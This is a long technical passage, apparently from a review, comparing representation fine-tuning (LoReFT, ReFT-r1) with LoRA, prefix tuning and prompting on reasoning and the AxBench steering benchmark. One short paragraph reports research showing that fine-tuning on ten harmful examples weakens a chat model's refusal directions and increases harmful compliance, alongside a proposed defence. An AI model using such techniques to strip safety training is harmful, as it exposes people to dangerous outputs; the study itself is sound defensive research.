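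Tying means that different positions in a layer share one set of trained parameters. The main text of *ReFT* defines the untied version as having a separate function for each position, but an appendix says that tying halves the parameter count. That fits only if the untied version has two functions, one for the first tokens and one for the last. The published sizes support the appendix. The best DiReFT setting was untied, with rank 16 in eight layers. Two functions per layer give 2 × 8 × (2 × 16 × 4,096 + 16) = 2,097,408 parameters, exactly the count for LoReFT's tied setting.

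### The 2024 results

The following scores are from April 2024 and mostly concern models released in 2023. For commonsense reasoning, the researchers trained one intervention on about 170,000 questions from eight datasets and tested it on each. The model had to give its choice without writing out any reasoning. For arithmetic, they trained on about 10,000 word problems with step-by-step solutions written by a language model, and tested on four datasets. They left out three other datasets because an earlier paper had accidentally put test problems from those datasets into the training data. The table gives average accuracy on LLaMA-7B in per cent. DoRA is a variant of LoRA, and parallel adapters run alongside the frozen modules.

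| Method | Parameters trained | Commonsense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.039% | 64.6 | 35.0 |
| Parallel adapters | 3.542% | 72.3 | 46.4 |
| LoRA | 0.826% | 74.7 | 46.9 |
| DoRA | 0.838% | 78.1 | not reported |
| DiReFT | 0.031% | 79.0 | 40.6 |
| LoReFT | 0.031% | 80.2 | 42.6 |

LoReFT also scored highest on the commonsense tasks with the three other models tested, though its lead over other methods varied. On Llama-3 8B, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.8% for LoRA and 85.2% for DoRA.

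For instruction following, the researchers trained Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback, a set of highly rated chatbot answers. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. LoReFT won 85.60% of comparisons with 0.0039% of the parameters, LoRA 81.48% with 0.1245%, and full fine-tuning 80.93%. LoReFT still won 81.91% after training on only 1,000 examples, a 64th of the data. (AxBench later tested LoReFT on a narrower job, making a model write about one given concept.)

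Full fine-tuning again scored below LoRA, although it can make any change that LoRA can. A small edit may help here by restricting what the model can learn from the data.

LoReFT's advantage mostly disappeared on small models. *ReFT* also compared it with LoRA on RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters in its base version and 350 million in its large one, using eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. LoReFT averaged 84.2 against LoRA's 84.7 on the base model, and 88.2 against 88.1 on the large one.

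### Two methods of the same size

The most useful comparison in the table is between prefix tuning and LoReFT, which train almost the same number of parameters on the same data with the same language-modelling objective. Their commonsense scores still differ by 15.6 points, and neither parameter count nor the training objective can easily explain a gap that large.

Much of the gap between the averages comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. Prefix tuning scored 42.1% on it and LoReFT 93.1%. Without HellaSwag, the gap shrinks to 10.6 points. A 51-point difference on one dataset seems more likely to come from poor training of the prefix than from a lack of capacity.

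The gap is 7.6 points on arithmetic and only 1.6 on GSM8K (26.0% against 24.4%). Editing the residual stream therefore does not reliably improve accuracy by 15 points over a prefix of the same size.

LoReFT and prefix-tuning also differ in more than location. LoReFT's edits depend on each token's state, while a prefix's keys and values are fixed. The settings for the two methods also came from different research groups.

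### How fair the comparison with LoRA was

*ReFT* took its LoRA, DoRA, adapter and prefix-tuning scores on these tasks from earlier papers. The researchers ran a separate hyperparameter search for LoReFT and trained it for longer, with six passes through the commonsense data compared with three for LoRA and DoRA. To check whether the extra training explained the result, they reran LoReFT with three passes and the same number of gradient steps. Its commonsense score fell only from 80.2% to 79.5%. On arithmetic, where the main LoReFT run used twelve passes, the score fell from 42.6% to 39.3%, leaving it 7.6 points behind LoRA.

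The differences in tuning don't all favour LoReFT. The researchers chose its settings using maths problems from GSM8K, then reused them for commonsense tasks without further search. They also say that many papers in this field choose settings by looking at test scores, which would inflate the borrowed baselines. Tuning on GSM8K should have helped LoReFT most on GSM8K, but its largest deficit against LoRA is on that benchmark, at 11.5 points. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain LoReFT's weakness in arithmetic.

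A better LoRA run might have closed the commonsense gap. DoRA at half its usual rank scored 77.5% with 0.427% of the parameters, so changing the update rule gained 2.8 points over LoRA with half as many trained parameters. *LoFiT* (2024), which introduces another method for editing representations, tunes its LoRA baseline more thoroughly. It compares different ranks and matrices, settles on rank 8, and then searches for the best learning rate on each dataset's validation set.

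Even with perfect tuning, LoRA and LoReFT would still differ in both location and parameter count. Their objective is the same, so it can't explain the gap in the 2024 scores. Those scores don't show whether the gap comes from location or parameter count.

### What changing the formula does

An appendix to *ReFT* contains a more controlled experiment, which changed only the formula and kept LoReFT's positions, layers, rank, training data and settings. DiReFT is the exception, since it used its own settings. The scores are averages over the four arithmetic datasets.

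| Edit | Parameters trained (7B) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb | 0.016% | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 0.016% | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 0.031% | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | 0.031% | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| LoReFT | 0.031% | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| DiReFT | 0.031% | 40.6 | 48.0 |

The edit h + Rᵀb adds the same vector to every edited token in a layer, so it is a steering vector. Changing it to h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) gains 5.8 points on the smaller model and 7.9 on the larger one, with no more trained parameters. This second edit replaces the token's components along the chosen directions with fixed values, so the size of the change depends on the token. Adding Wh to b makes the new values depend on the token too, which gains another 5.5 and 2.2 points but doubles the parameter count.

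The nominal parameter counts are somewhat misleading for the first edit. Rᵀb is a single vector with 4,096 entries however many rows R has, so training eight rows to produce it takes eight times as many parameters as the edit can use. The gain from subtracting Rh could therefore come from extra usable capacity as well as from dependence on the input, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The three full-size edits with the same settings score within 0.6 points of each other, as expected, because algebraically they can all make the same changes. DiReFT's lower score therefore probably comes from its settings, although the appendix doesn't report results for DiReFT's formula with LoReFT's settings.

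Adding a constant vector directly to the residual stream (first row) did worse than prefix tuning on one model and slightly better on the other. Prefix tuning scored 35.0% on the 7B model and 38.8% on the 13B model. On these tasks, editing the representations of existing tokens gave no clear benefit over prefix tuning unless the edit depended on those representations.

*Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that LoReFT is too coarse for knowledge editing because it applies the same linear update to all inputs. Knowledge editing aims to change one fact and leave related facts alone, but a linear edit that generalises to all the ways of asking about the fact tends to disturb nearby representations.

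### Why arithmetic was harder

*ReFT* attributes the weak arithmetic scores to harder tasks and longer solutions, arguing that greater length "necessarily reduces the effect of the intervention". The effect of length is plausible because the edited prompt tokens compete for attention with every new token, just as a prefix competes with the input. If all tokens received equal attention, 14 edited positions in a 100-token prompt would receive 14% of it at the start of the response and under 5% after 200 generated tokens. A commonsense answer takes only a few tokens, and the first is predicted directly from an edited position.

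Length can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did best on instruction following, where answers can run to hundreds of words. For that task, it edited only ten prompt positions in four layers. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers trained a rank-1 edit of the last prompt token, in a single layer, to make LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The edit had 4,097 trained parameters, and in most of the layers tried it made the model reproduce 2,048 tokens without an error, compared with a limit of 128 when the target was random tokens.

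*Alice* was almost certainly in the model's pretraining data. Once the edit has selected the book, each correct word helps the model predict the next one, so the edit doesn't need to keep acting. Instruction following may be similar, since a well-organised opening makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. A maths solution needs a new calculation at each step, and starting in the right format doesn't make the next calculation correct. On this account, length hurts when the model must keep doing something it does badly without help. The 2024 experiments don't test this, because their longer problems were also harder.

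The small parameter count is a weaker explanation, since later studies obtained gains in reasoning from even smaller trained edits.

### Later comparisons on reasoning

Two later papers compared LoReFT with LoRA on maths, and both found that LoRA did better. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, tested Llama-2 7B on GSM8K. The model solved 14.6% of the problems without fine-tuning, 29.0% with LoReFT, and 38.5% with LoRA at rank 64. With LoRA at rank 8, it still solved 36.7%, and LoRA trained only 0.103% of the model's parameters. That is about three times LoReFT's share, compared with 27 times in the 2024 comparison. LoRA did not need most of the extra parameters on this task, so the 2024 ratio greatly exaggerates how many more it needs than LoReFT.

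Huang and colleagues then kept the LoReFT formula but changed the positions. Their method, CRFT, uses attention weights, either alone or multiplied by the gradient of the loss, to find tokens that pass on a lot of information. Some versions choose tokens that attend mainly to themselves, and others choose tokens that receive a lot of attention from other tokens. The chosen positions can differ between prompts and between layers.

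All twelve versions beat the fixed rule of editing the first seven and last seven tokens, scoring from 29.6% to 32.8% with half as many trained parameters. This is fairly direct evidence that location matters, although the headline gain of 3.8 points comes from the best version and the smallest gain is 0.6. In one version, loosening the threshold to edit more tokens raised the score from 29.6% to 33.2%, which is still 3.5 points below rank-8 LoRA.

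Huang and colleagues' commonsense experiments also bear on the effect of long responses. The 2024 training data contained only answers, so they made a new set of 60,000 questions with reasoning steps. LoReFT trained on this set scored 61.2% on SocialIQA, which covers social situations, and 58.6% on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. In 2024, with the same base model and answer-only training data, LoReFT had scored 80.8% and 82.3%. The drop fits the idea that LoReFT works best when the answer comes immediately, but the new training set was also much smaller. Without a LoRA run on the new set, we can't tell how much LoRA's scores would have dropped.

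Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested newer models that already had instruction training. They trained on the same set of 10,000 arithmetic problems and averaged accuracy over three maths benchmarks. Their own method is BREP. One of the baselines, RED, multiplies each entry of a hidden representation by a trained number and adds a trained vector, in every layer and at every position, including generated tokens.

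| Model | Untrained | LoRA | RED | LoReFT | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 84.8 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 76.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | 91.4 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.4 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 86.5 | 93.5 |

LoReFT made every model worse than it was before training, and LoRA gained at most 0.9 points. The original LLaMA had to learn how to work through a problem, but these models could already do it. Unlike the 2024 results, the table mainly measures how much each method damages a skill the model already has.

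RED edits every generated token, yet it scores below LoRA on all five models. If LoReFT's only problem were that its edits stop at the end of the prompt, RED should have done much better. RED does beat LoReFT on all five models, but the two methods also use different formulas. With PRM800K as a harder training set and two competition-level tests, LoReFT beats RED on all three Qwen models, by more than 30 points on Qwen3 8B. So extending the edits to the response does not reliably fix the problem.

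Liang and colleagues looked for the causes of math errors in a model with RED-style edits. They had the edited model begin solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and the original model finish them. The longer the edited model's opening, the further results fell below those of the original model working alone. They also found a direction in the hidden representations that tracks the size of numbers. Pushing representations along it caused mistakes in four-digit addition, and many of the trained edits pushed past the threshold they had set for harmful interference.

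The second finding explains only part of the problem. The researchers attribute 21 mistakes, or 18.4% of all errors, to confused or forgotten numbers. Neither test included LoReFT, which edits representations only at prompt positions.

BREP keeps the scale-and-add form but trains only on the opening tokens of each solution, edits only the first few generated tokens, and controls the size of the added vector. It beats LoRA's average on all five models. The form of the edit hardly changed, so the improvement over RED must come from the edited positions, the truncated training data or the limit on size, and probably from a combination. On both Qwen3 models, BREP scores within 0.2 points of the original model, so some of its success may come from leaving most of the solution unedited.

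### HEFT: LoRA followed by LoReFT

In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) combined LoRA and LoReFT so that LoRA would make a broad adjustment to the weights and LoReFT would then refine the hidden representations. Hill trained Llama-2 7B Chat with rank-8 LoRA, merged the result into the weights, froze them, and then trained a rank-4 LoReFT edit to the last prompt token's representation after layer 15. Hill tested the model on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a Wikipedia passage. The 2024 experiments had used the same dataset without the passages.

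| Training | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT, 20 epochs | 83.36% | 2 h 19 min |
| LoRA, 20 epochs | 85.05% | 6 h 52 min |
| LoRA then LoReFT, 3 epochs each | 85.17% | 1 h 23 min |
| LoRA then LoReFT, 20 epochs each | 85.47% | 9 h 11 min |

Hill calls this a "profound synergistic effect", but the results don't support that. Out of 3,270 test questions, the short combined run answered about four more correctly than LoRA alone. The sampling error on each score is about 0.6 percentage points, five times that difference. The time saving looks more substantial, but there is no three-epoch run of LoRA alone to compare against. LoRA may have reached 85% by then and gained nothing from the other 17 epochs.

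In the published training script, the two stages also trained on different parts of the text. LoRA trained on all of it, including the passage and the question, while LoReFT trained only on the answer. The answer is a single word, so most of LoRA's loss came from predicting Wikipedia text. Any benefit from the second stage could come from training only on answers, and a second round of LoRA trained that way might have done as well. Both methods also used the same learning rate, without a search for the best value.

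The LoReFT-only result may be more interesting, because an edit with 32,772 trained parameters, at one token and one layer, came within 1.7 points of LoRA. BoolQ suits this edit well because the edited token directly produces the answer.

### Side effects on refusals

LoReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can still weaken a chat model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on ten harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with ReFT, and tracked the directions in its hidden representations that are associated with refusing. Both methods quickly weakened the model's use of those directions, and the model complied with harmful requests more often.

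Their remedy keeps the LoReFT formula and adds a loss term that penalizes any part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions. They report that models trained this way resist attacks about as well as the original model and still learn the new task.

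## AxBench and its comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and steering

Most of the tests of LoReFT so far had a correct answer. Concept steering instead requires the model to work a given theme into its answer to any request, even an unrelated one. In 2025, a team of eight based mainly at Stanford University, including all seven people who wrote *ReFT*, built *AxBench* to test this. It was the first benchmark to compare written prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors on the same test.

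### From a concept to a steered answer

The benchmark uses two of Google's instruction-trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Single-layer methods act at layer 10 or 20 of the smaller model and at layer 20 or 31 of the larger one. Each of these four sites has its own list of 500 concepts, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn many thousands of directions, called features, and break each hidden representation down into a few of them. Each concept is the label that a language model had already given to a feature, based on text that activates it.

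Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept into its answer. The other half pair different instructions with ordinary answers. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reprints an example in which the instruction asks what a fixed asset is and the concept is biochemical compounds. The answer compares a fixed asset to a protein structure, then mentions enzymes and nucleic acids. Training starts over for each concept, so LoRA's score at one site is an average over 500 separately trained updates.

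Prompting needs no training. GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and the model reads it before the user's request.

The test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of general user requests. If a method has an adjustable strength, the model answers all ten at each of 14 steering factors. The answers to five instructions determine the best factor, and the score uses only the answers to the other five at that factor. For 500 concepts, the model gives 14 × 10 × 500 = 70,000 answers per method at each site, of which 2,500 count.

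### One zero is enough

A language model judges each answer on whether it contains the concept, whether it responds to the instruction and whether it is fluent. Each of these scores is 0, 1 or 2. If they are c, r and f, the overall steering score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three is 0.

Suppose an answer about fixed assets is relevant and fluent but mentions biochemistry only in passing. It scores 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so its overall score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. Another answer discusses enzymes at length and reads well but never explains what a fixed asset is. It scores 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.33, but its overall score is 0. Emphasizing the concept more therefore can't compensate for ignoring the question.

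Because the judge gives whole numbers, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 overall. Every score above zero is at least 1, so the share of answers that score above zero can't exceed the mean score. A method with a mean of 0.165, for example, gets a zero on at least one of the three criteria in at least 83.5% of its answers.

### The original results

The table gives the overall steering scores from *AxBench*, averaged over the four sites except where noted.

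| Method | What it changes | Where its values come from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text before the request | GPT-4o-mini writes it | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Hidden representations of prompt tokens, four layers | Training on examples | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Training on examples | 0.676 (2B model, 20 concepts only) |
| LoRA | Weights in four layers | Training on examples | 0.615 |
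| ReFT-r1 | One vector, one layer | Training for detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | One vector, one layer | Averages over examples | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | One feature, one layer | Training without concept labels | 0.165 |
| Plain steering vector | One vector, one layer | Training on examples | 0.026 |

Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes from the larger model. On the 2B model, the two were effectively tied, with prompting scoring 0.698 and 0.731 on the two concept lists and LoReFT scoring 0.701 and 0.722. On the 9B model, prompting rose to about 1.07 on both lists, while LoReFT rose only to 0.777 and 0.764. Prompting gained more because the larger model is better at following written instructions.

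More trained parameters didn't mean a higher score. Full fine-tuning of the 2B model adjusts about 2.6 billion parameters, but it scored slightly below LoReFT's average of 0.712 on that model. With only 20 concepts, that difference could easily be noise, but full fine-tuning showed no sign of the large advantage one would expect if parameter count were the bottleneck. ReFT-r1 trains a single vector, with 2,304 entries on the 2B model, and scored 0.633 at layer 10, which is 90% of LoReFT's score at that layer.

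Depth seems to matter more. Prompting doesn't act at a particular layer, and LoReFT edits the same four layers for both 9B lists. Their scores barely differ between the lists, so the lists are probably about equally difficult. But ReFT-r1's score falls from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31, and difference of means falls from 0.322 to 0.158, even though each method keeps the same form, size and way of finding its vector. The later edit may work less well because fewer layers remain to turn it into words.

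Some of the drop could still come from the choice of training settings. When Wu and colleagues retrained ordinary steering vectors, the score fell from 0.788 to 0.580 between the same two layers. They had chosen the settings at layers 16, 20 and 24 and reused them at layer 31.

### ReFT-r1: one vector for detection and steering

*AxBench* also tests concept detection, which means telling from a model's hidden representations whether a text contains a concept. Representation-based methods such as difference of means did best at this. Difference of means subtracts the average representation of texts without the concept from the average representation of texts with it. The resulting direction separates the two kinds of text well, but adding it to the model's hidden representations steers the model poorly.

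ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, is the benchmark's own method and trains one vector w to do both jobs. It starts by giving each token a detection score:

a_i = max(0, h_i · w)

It then takes the k highest detection scores in the sequence, averages them, and adds w to every token's representation with that average as the strength:

h_i becomes h_i + (average of the k highest scores) × w

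Training minimises the language-modelling loss on example answers, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the detection scores outside the top k. If four tokens have dot products of 4, 2, 0.5 and −1 with w, and k is 2, their detection scores are 4, 2, 0.5 and 0. The top two scores average 3, so every token receives 3w, and the penalty applies to the remaining 0.5.

The language-modelling loss pushes the direction w towards making the wanted answer more likely. It also affects detection, because the edit has no strength unless w lines up with at least a few tokens. The penalty reduces w's response to all the other tokens. After training, users can find the concept with the detection score alone, or steer with w at a strength they choose.

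The comparison between ReFT-r1 and difference of means is the most informative one in the table about the training signal. Both methods steer by adding one vector in one layer, but ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high (0.543 against 0.239). A direction can evidently be good for recognising a concept without being good for producing it. Training on answers doesn't guarantee a high score, however, since the plain steering vector was also trained on answers and scored 0.026. Better training later fixed this failure without changing the form of the edit.

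### What the gap between LoReFT and LoRA can show

LoReFT beat LoRA by 0.126 points. With 2,000 concepts in total, the gap is unlikely to be sampling noise. Both methods used the same training examples and a language-modelling objective.

In their rerun, Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's four layers for both LoReFT and LoRA (5, 10, 15 and 20 in the 2B model, and 12, 20, 31 and 39 in the 9B model). They set the rank to 4 for both, and LoReFT edited the first five and last five prompt tokens with tied parameters. On the 2B model, this LoReFT edit trains 4 × (2 × 4 × 2,304 + 4) = 73,744 parameters. A rank-4 LoRA update to one square matrix of the same width in each of the four layers would train almost as many, 73,728.

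Wu and colleagues tried 72 training configurations for each combination of method and objective. With the language-modelling objective, LoReFT averaged 0.751 over the four sites and LoRA averaged 0.640, so LoReFT still scored higher after a more careful search. The gap was about 0.06 on the 2B model and 0.16 on the 9B model.

If the budgets are this close, neither parameter count nor objective explains the gap. Location is the natural candidate, but LoReFT and LoRA change different tokens and different components, and their formulas also differ. Testing which of these differences matters would require running LoReFT's formula at every token, or applying LoRA's update only at the ten prompt tokens that LoReFT edits.

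The ranking also reversed on newer models. On Gemma-3-12B, with the same objective, LoRA scored 0.943 and LoReFT 0.714. On Gemma-3-27B, LoRA scored 0.974 and LoReFT only 0.129, though Wu and colleagues hadn't tuned LoReFT for that model because doing so would have taken too much compute. They suspect that more tuning would help both methods.

The limit on answer length also rose, from 128 tokens in the Gemma-2 tests to 768 in the Gemma-3 tests, which fits the earlier explanation of LoReFT's trouble with long answers. But the models, training data and layers changed at the same time, so length may not be the reason. Either way, LoReFT's lead on AxBench doesn't support a general claim that editing hidden representations beats editing weights.

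### Is the test unfair to everything except prompting?

AxBench defines every concept by a short phrase, so a prompt can ask for it directly. Gemma's developers also trained the model to follow such requests. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, say that the prompt baseline can seem unfair for this reason, but accept that its success matters for most practical purposes. A trained edit might be more useful when the target is hard to describe but easy to illustrate, like one writer's style, but AxBench provides little evidence about such cases.

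Steering vectors save little memory compared with a prompt, although efficiency is the usual argument for them. Wu calculates in *On representation steering* that a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5% of the stored keys and values in a 4,096-token context. The better argument for vectors applies when users try to override the prompt, because an edit inside the model doesn't depend on the model obeying one instruction over another.

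Wu and colleagues point out that trained methods are also at a disadvantage because their training instructions can differ from the test instructions. Each concept belongs to text, code or mathematics, and its training instructions come from the same category. A mathematical concept might have training instructions from GSM8K, for example. The test instructions all come from AlpacaEval, so a method trained on maths problems has to put its concept into answers to quite different requests. Prompting avoids this mismatch because it uses no training data. Scores differed considerably between the three categories, and for the Gemma-3 experiments the researchers drew all training instructions from the general text pool.

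The 128-token limit probably lowers prompting's scores. Wu and colleagues tested prompted models at different answer lengths, and for almost all of them the score kept rising with length. The average was highest at 768 tokens. In the Gemma-3 tests, which used that limit and the new training data, prompting still beat every trained method, scoring 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B.

One later method, HyperSteer, has scored slightly higher than prompting on the original test. It uses a second network to generate steering vectors. On the leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository, HyperSteer averages 0.917 and prompting averages 0.894, but HyperSteer has results for only two of the four sites. On those two, prompting averages 0.903, and HyperSteer leads by 0.011 on one and 0.016 on the other. Even near parity with prompting is a big improvement for a method that edits hidden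 representations.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o-mini wrote the example answers and the steering prompts, and it also acts as the judge. If its criteria for whether an answer includes a concept are unusual, methods that imitate its answers could benefit. The scores do seem repeatable. When Wu and colleagues ran the same configuration three times, the highest steering scores differed by at most 0.05, which is much smaller than any of the gaps between LoReFT, ReFT-r1 and difference of means.

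Repeatable scores can still be consistently wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that fully matched the target topic but got a concept score of 0, which reduces the overall score to 0 under the harmonic mean. They suggest giving the judge a few worked examples, since it gets only written instructions. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some aspects of the answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. The trial found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

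Wu and colleagues also suspect that the judge gives longer answers higher scores, because they got high scores when they trained without the token that marks the end of an answer. This could distort comparisons between methods whose answers tend to differ in length, although cutting every answer off at 128 tokens limits the effect.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The low score for sparse autoencoders was the benchmark's most controversial result. In 2024, Anthropic had strengthened one sparse autoencoder feature inside Claude, producing a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and this made features look like a promising way to control models. Sparse autoencoders are also appealing because a single one yields thousands of possible steering directions without labelled examples.

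Each concept in AxBench comes from the automatic label of a sparse autoencoder feature. This could favour sparse autoencoders, but it can also hurt them when a label is wrong. A label describes text that activates the feature, and strengthening that feature may make the model write about something else. The judge then gives the output a zero because the labelled concept is missing. A wrong label doesn't hurt prompting or LoRA in this way, because the model is prompted or trained to produce whatever the label describes.

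AxBench partially checks this with a variant called SAE-A, which ignores the label's original feature and picks the one that best detects the concept in the training examples. At layer 10 of the 2B model, SAE-A scored 0.166 on steering, compared with 0.177 for the original feature, so choosing a better detector didn't help. The best detection method in the benchmark was also poor at steering.

Steering works much better when features are chosen by their effect on the output. An entry from Arad and colleagues on Stanford NLP's leaderboard filters features this way and averages 0.508 at the two 9B sites, compared with 0.166 for unfiltered features and 0.516 for ReFT-r1. The edit is still one direction in one layer, so the gain comes from the choice of direction.

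Jørgensen and Hansen went further and relabeled the features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They discarded tags with too few posts and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32 and scored the answers as AxBench does. On several forums, the features did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline.

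Prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher than Jørgensen and Hansen's sparse autoencoders, despite their title's claim that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". The comparison with LoRA is also unequal, because LoRA had to produce 500 assigned concepts per site, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for concepts that the sparse autoencoder already represented well and kept the best. They also chose the strength for each feature using 20 instructions with repeated cross-validation, which is more reliable than choosing it from five instructions.

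The tags were probably easier targets as well, because prompting also scored higher on them than on the old labels. Scores on this scale depend heavily on the target. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring to steer models towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering facts to creating. Its method scored 1.399 on the "Evaluate" level and below 0.51 on "Remember". Comparing sparse autoencoders with LoRA properly would require training LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags.

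Jørgensen and Hansen have good evidence that easier labels do not explain all of the improvement. On the concept score alone, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed, so the features do tend to produce the topics in their new labels. They also steered with 100 randomly chosen features under the old labels and got scores close to the original ones, so their steering code probably did not cause the improvement. Even with the old labels, the features their procedure selected steered better than random ones.

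The original result therefore reflects the practice of picking a feature by its automatic label more than it reflects what sparse autoencoders contain. The result still matters to anyone who wants to steer toward a specific concept, since the autoencoder may not have a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

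### The missing soft prompts

*AxBench* describes soft prompts and prefix tuning as related work but tests only steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT. Its public leaderboard is for rank-1 steering. No published study appears to have added soft prompts or prefix tuning to the comparison on the same concepts.

The absence of soft prompts from the comparison is unfortunate, because they link prompting, the best method in the table, to the trained methods. A soft prompt's vectors can equal the embeddings of real tokens, so a soft prompt of the same length and in the same position could reproduce whatever a written prompt achieves. On AxBench, it could in principle score 0.894 or better, but training would have to find those vectors from a few dozen examples per concept, and the prefix-tuning results on GoEmotions show that such training can perform very badly.

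The soft prompt in this experiment would be easy to match to LoReFT in size. On Gemma-2-2B, a soft prompt of 32 vectors has 32 × 2,304 = 73,728 trained parameters, almost exactly as many as the rank-4 LoReFT edit. Both could use the same examples and language-modelling loss. On the 9B model, LoReFT scores well below written prompting. If the soft prompt came close to written prompting there, its advantage over LoReFT would come from adding context at the input. If it scored far below written prompting, the problem would be in training, since adding context at the input is already known to be sufficient.

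## Changing the training objective while the form of the edit stays the same

The plain steering vector averaged 0.026 on AxBench, although Stanford NLP trained it with the same language-modelling objective as LoRA and LoReFT. Later in 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a vector at the same four sites with the same objective, and it averaged 0.650. When they switched to their own preference objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS), the average rose to 0.720.

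Most of the improvement therefore came before anyone changed the loss. "Training signal" often covers three separate things: the data, the loss and the treatment of strength. The data are the example answers, and the loss is the formula that turns the model's probabilities for those answers into a number to minimise. The treatment of strength determines how strongly the edit acts during training and how users set that strength afterwards. Wu and colleagues' main experiment varies the loss across three forms of edit, but the data and the treatment of strength don't always stay the same.

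### Repairing the plain steering vector

In the original benchmark, training added the vector with a fixed steering factor of 1. Wu and colleagues instead drew the factor at random during training from ten values between 2 and 20, a method they call factor sampling. The loss and the number of trained parameters stayed essentially the same, though their formula also has a one-number bias. The table gives the overall steering scores.

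| Factor during training | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Sampled | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |

Both rows use the best of 14 factors at test time, so the option of choosing a factor afterwards can't explain the gap.

The vector probably failed at strength 1 because it was too short. Hidden representations in these layers have large norms, so adding a short vector changes them little. Wu and colleagues' trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and they chose the factors so that factor times length roughly matched the typical length of a hidden representation.

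Their settings for the 2B model show how much this matters. With 72 examples, batches of 12 and six passes through the data, training makes 36 updates. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each entry of the vector by roughly the learning rate at each update, and the learning rate falls steadily from 0.04 to zero. Each of the 2,304 entries can therefore move by about 0.74, which limits the change in the vector's length to about 0.74 × √2,304 ≈ 36. A vector of that length produces an edit of length about 390 at the average sampled factor of 11, compared with 36 at a factor of 1.

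Scaling up a weak vector after training may not make it effective, because the direction that works best at low strength may not work at high strength. The original test may also have skipped the right strengths, because it multiplied each steering factor by the largest detection score found on the evaluation texts. A vector trained at strength 1 may therefore never have been tested near strength 1.

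Wu and colleagues tuned the other training settings as well as adding factor sampling. When they compared tuning runs with and without sampling, the scores varied far more without it. Sampling therefore seems to make good results easier to reach, though a lucky choice of learning rate and training length might achieve something similar. Bao and colleagues later got good scores by training the factor together with the vector, which is further evidence that strength was the problem.

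LoRA and LoReFT gained little from sampled factors and new tuning, which raised their averages by only 0.025 and 0.010 over the original benchmark's fixed factor. Their formulas multiply the hidden representation (or, for LoRA, the input to a weight matrix) by trained numbers, so the edit grows with the vector it acts on. ReFT-r1's training strength also depends on the hidden representations, which may explain why it worked with a single vector while the plain vector failed.

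### BiPO and its reference model

Bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO) is the earlier preference objective in the comparison. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* after finding that vectors computed from activations often failed to change what a model wrote. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks whether to keep a buried hoard of gold secret. They appended the answer favouring secrecy and added a computed "wealth-seeking" vector, but Llama-2 still went on to recommend honesty. The activations at the answer letter evidently didn't represent the behaviour the letter stood for.

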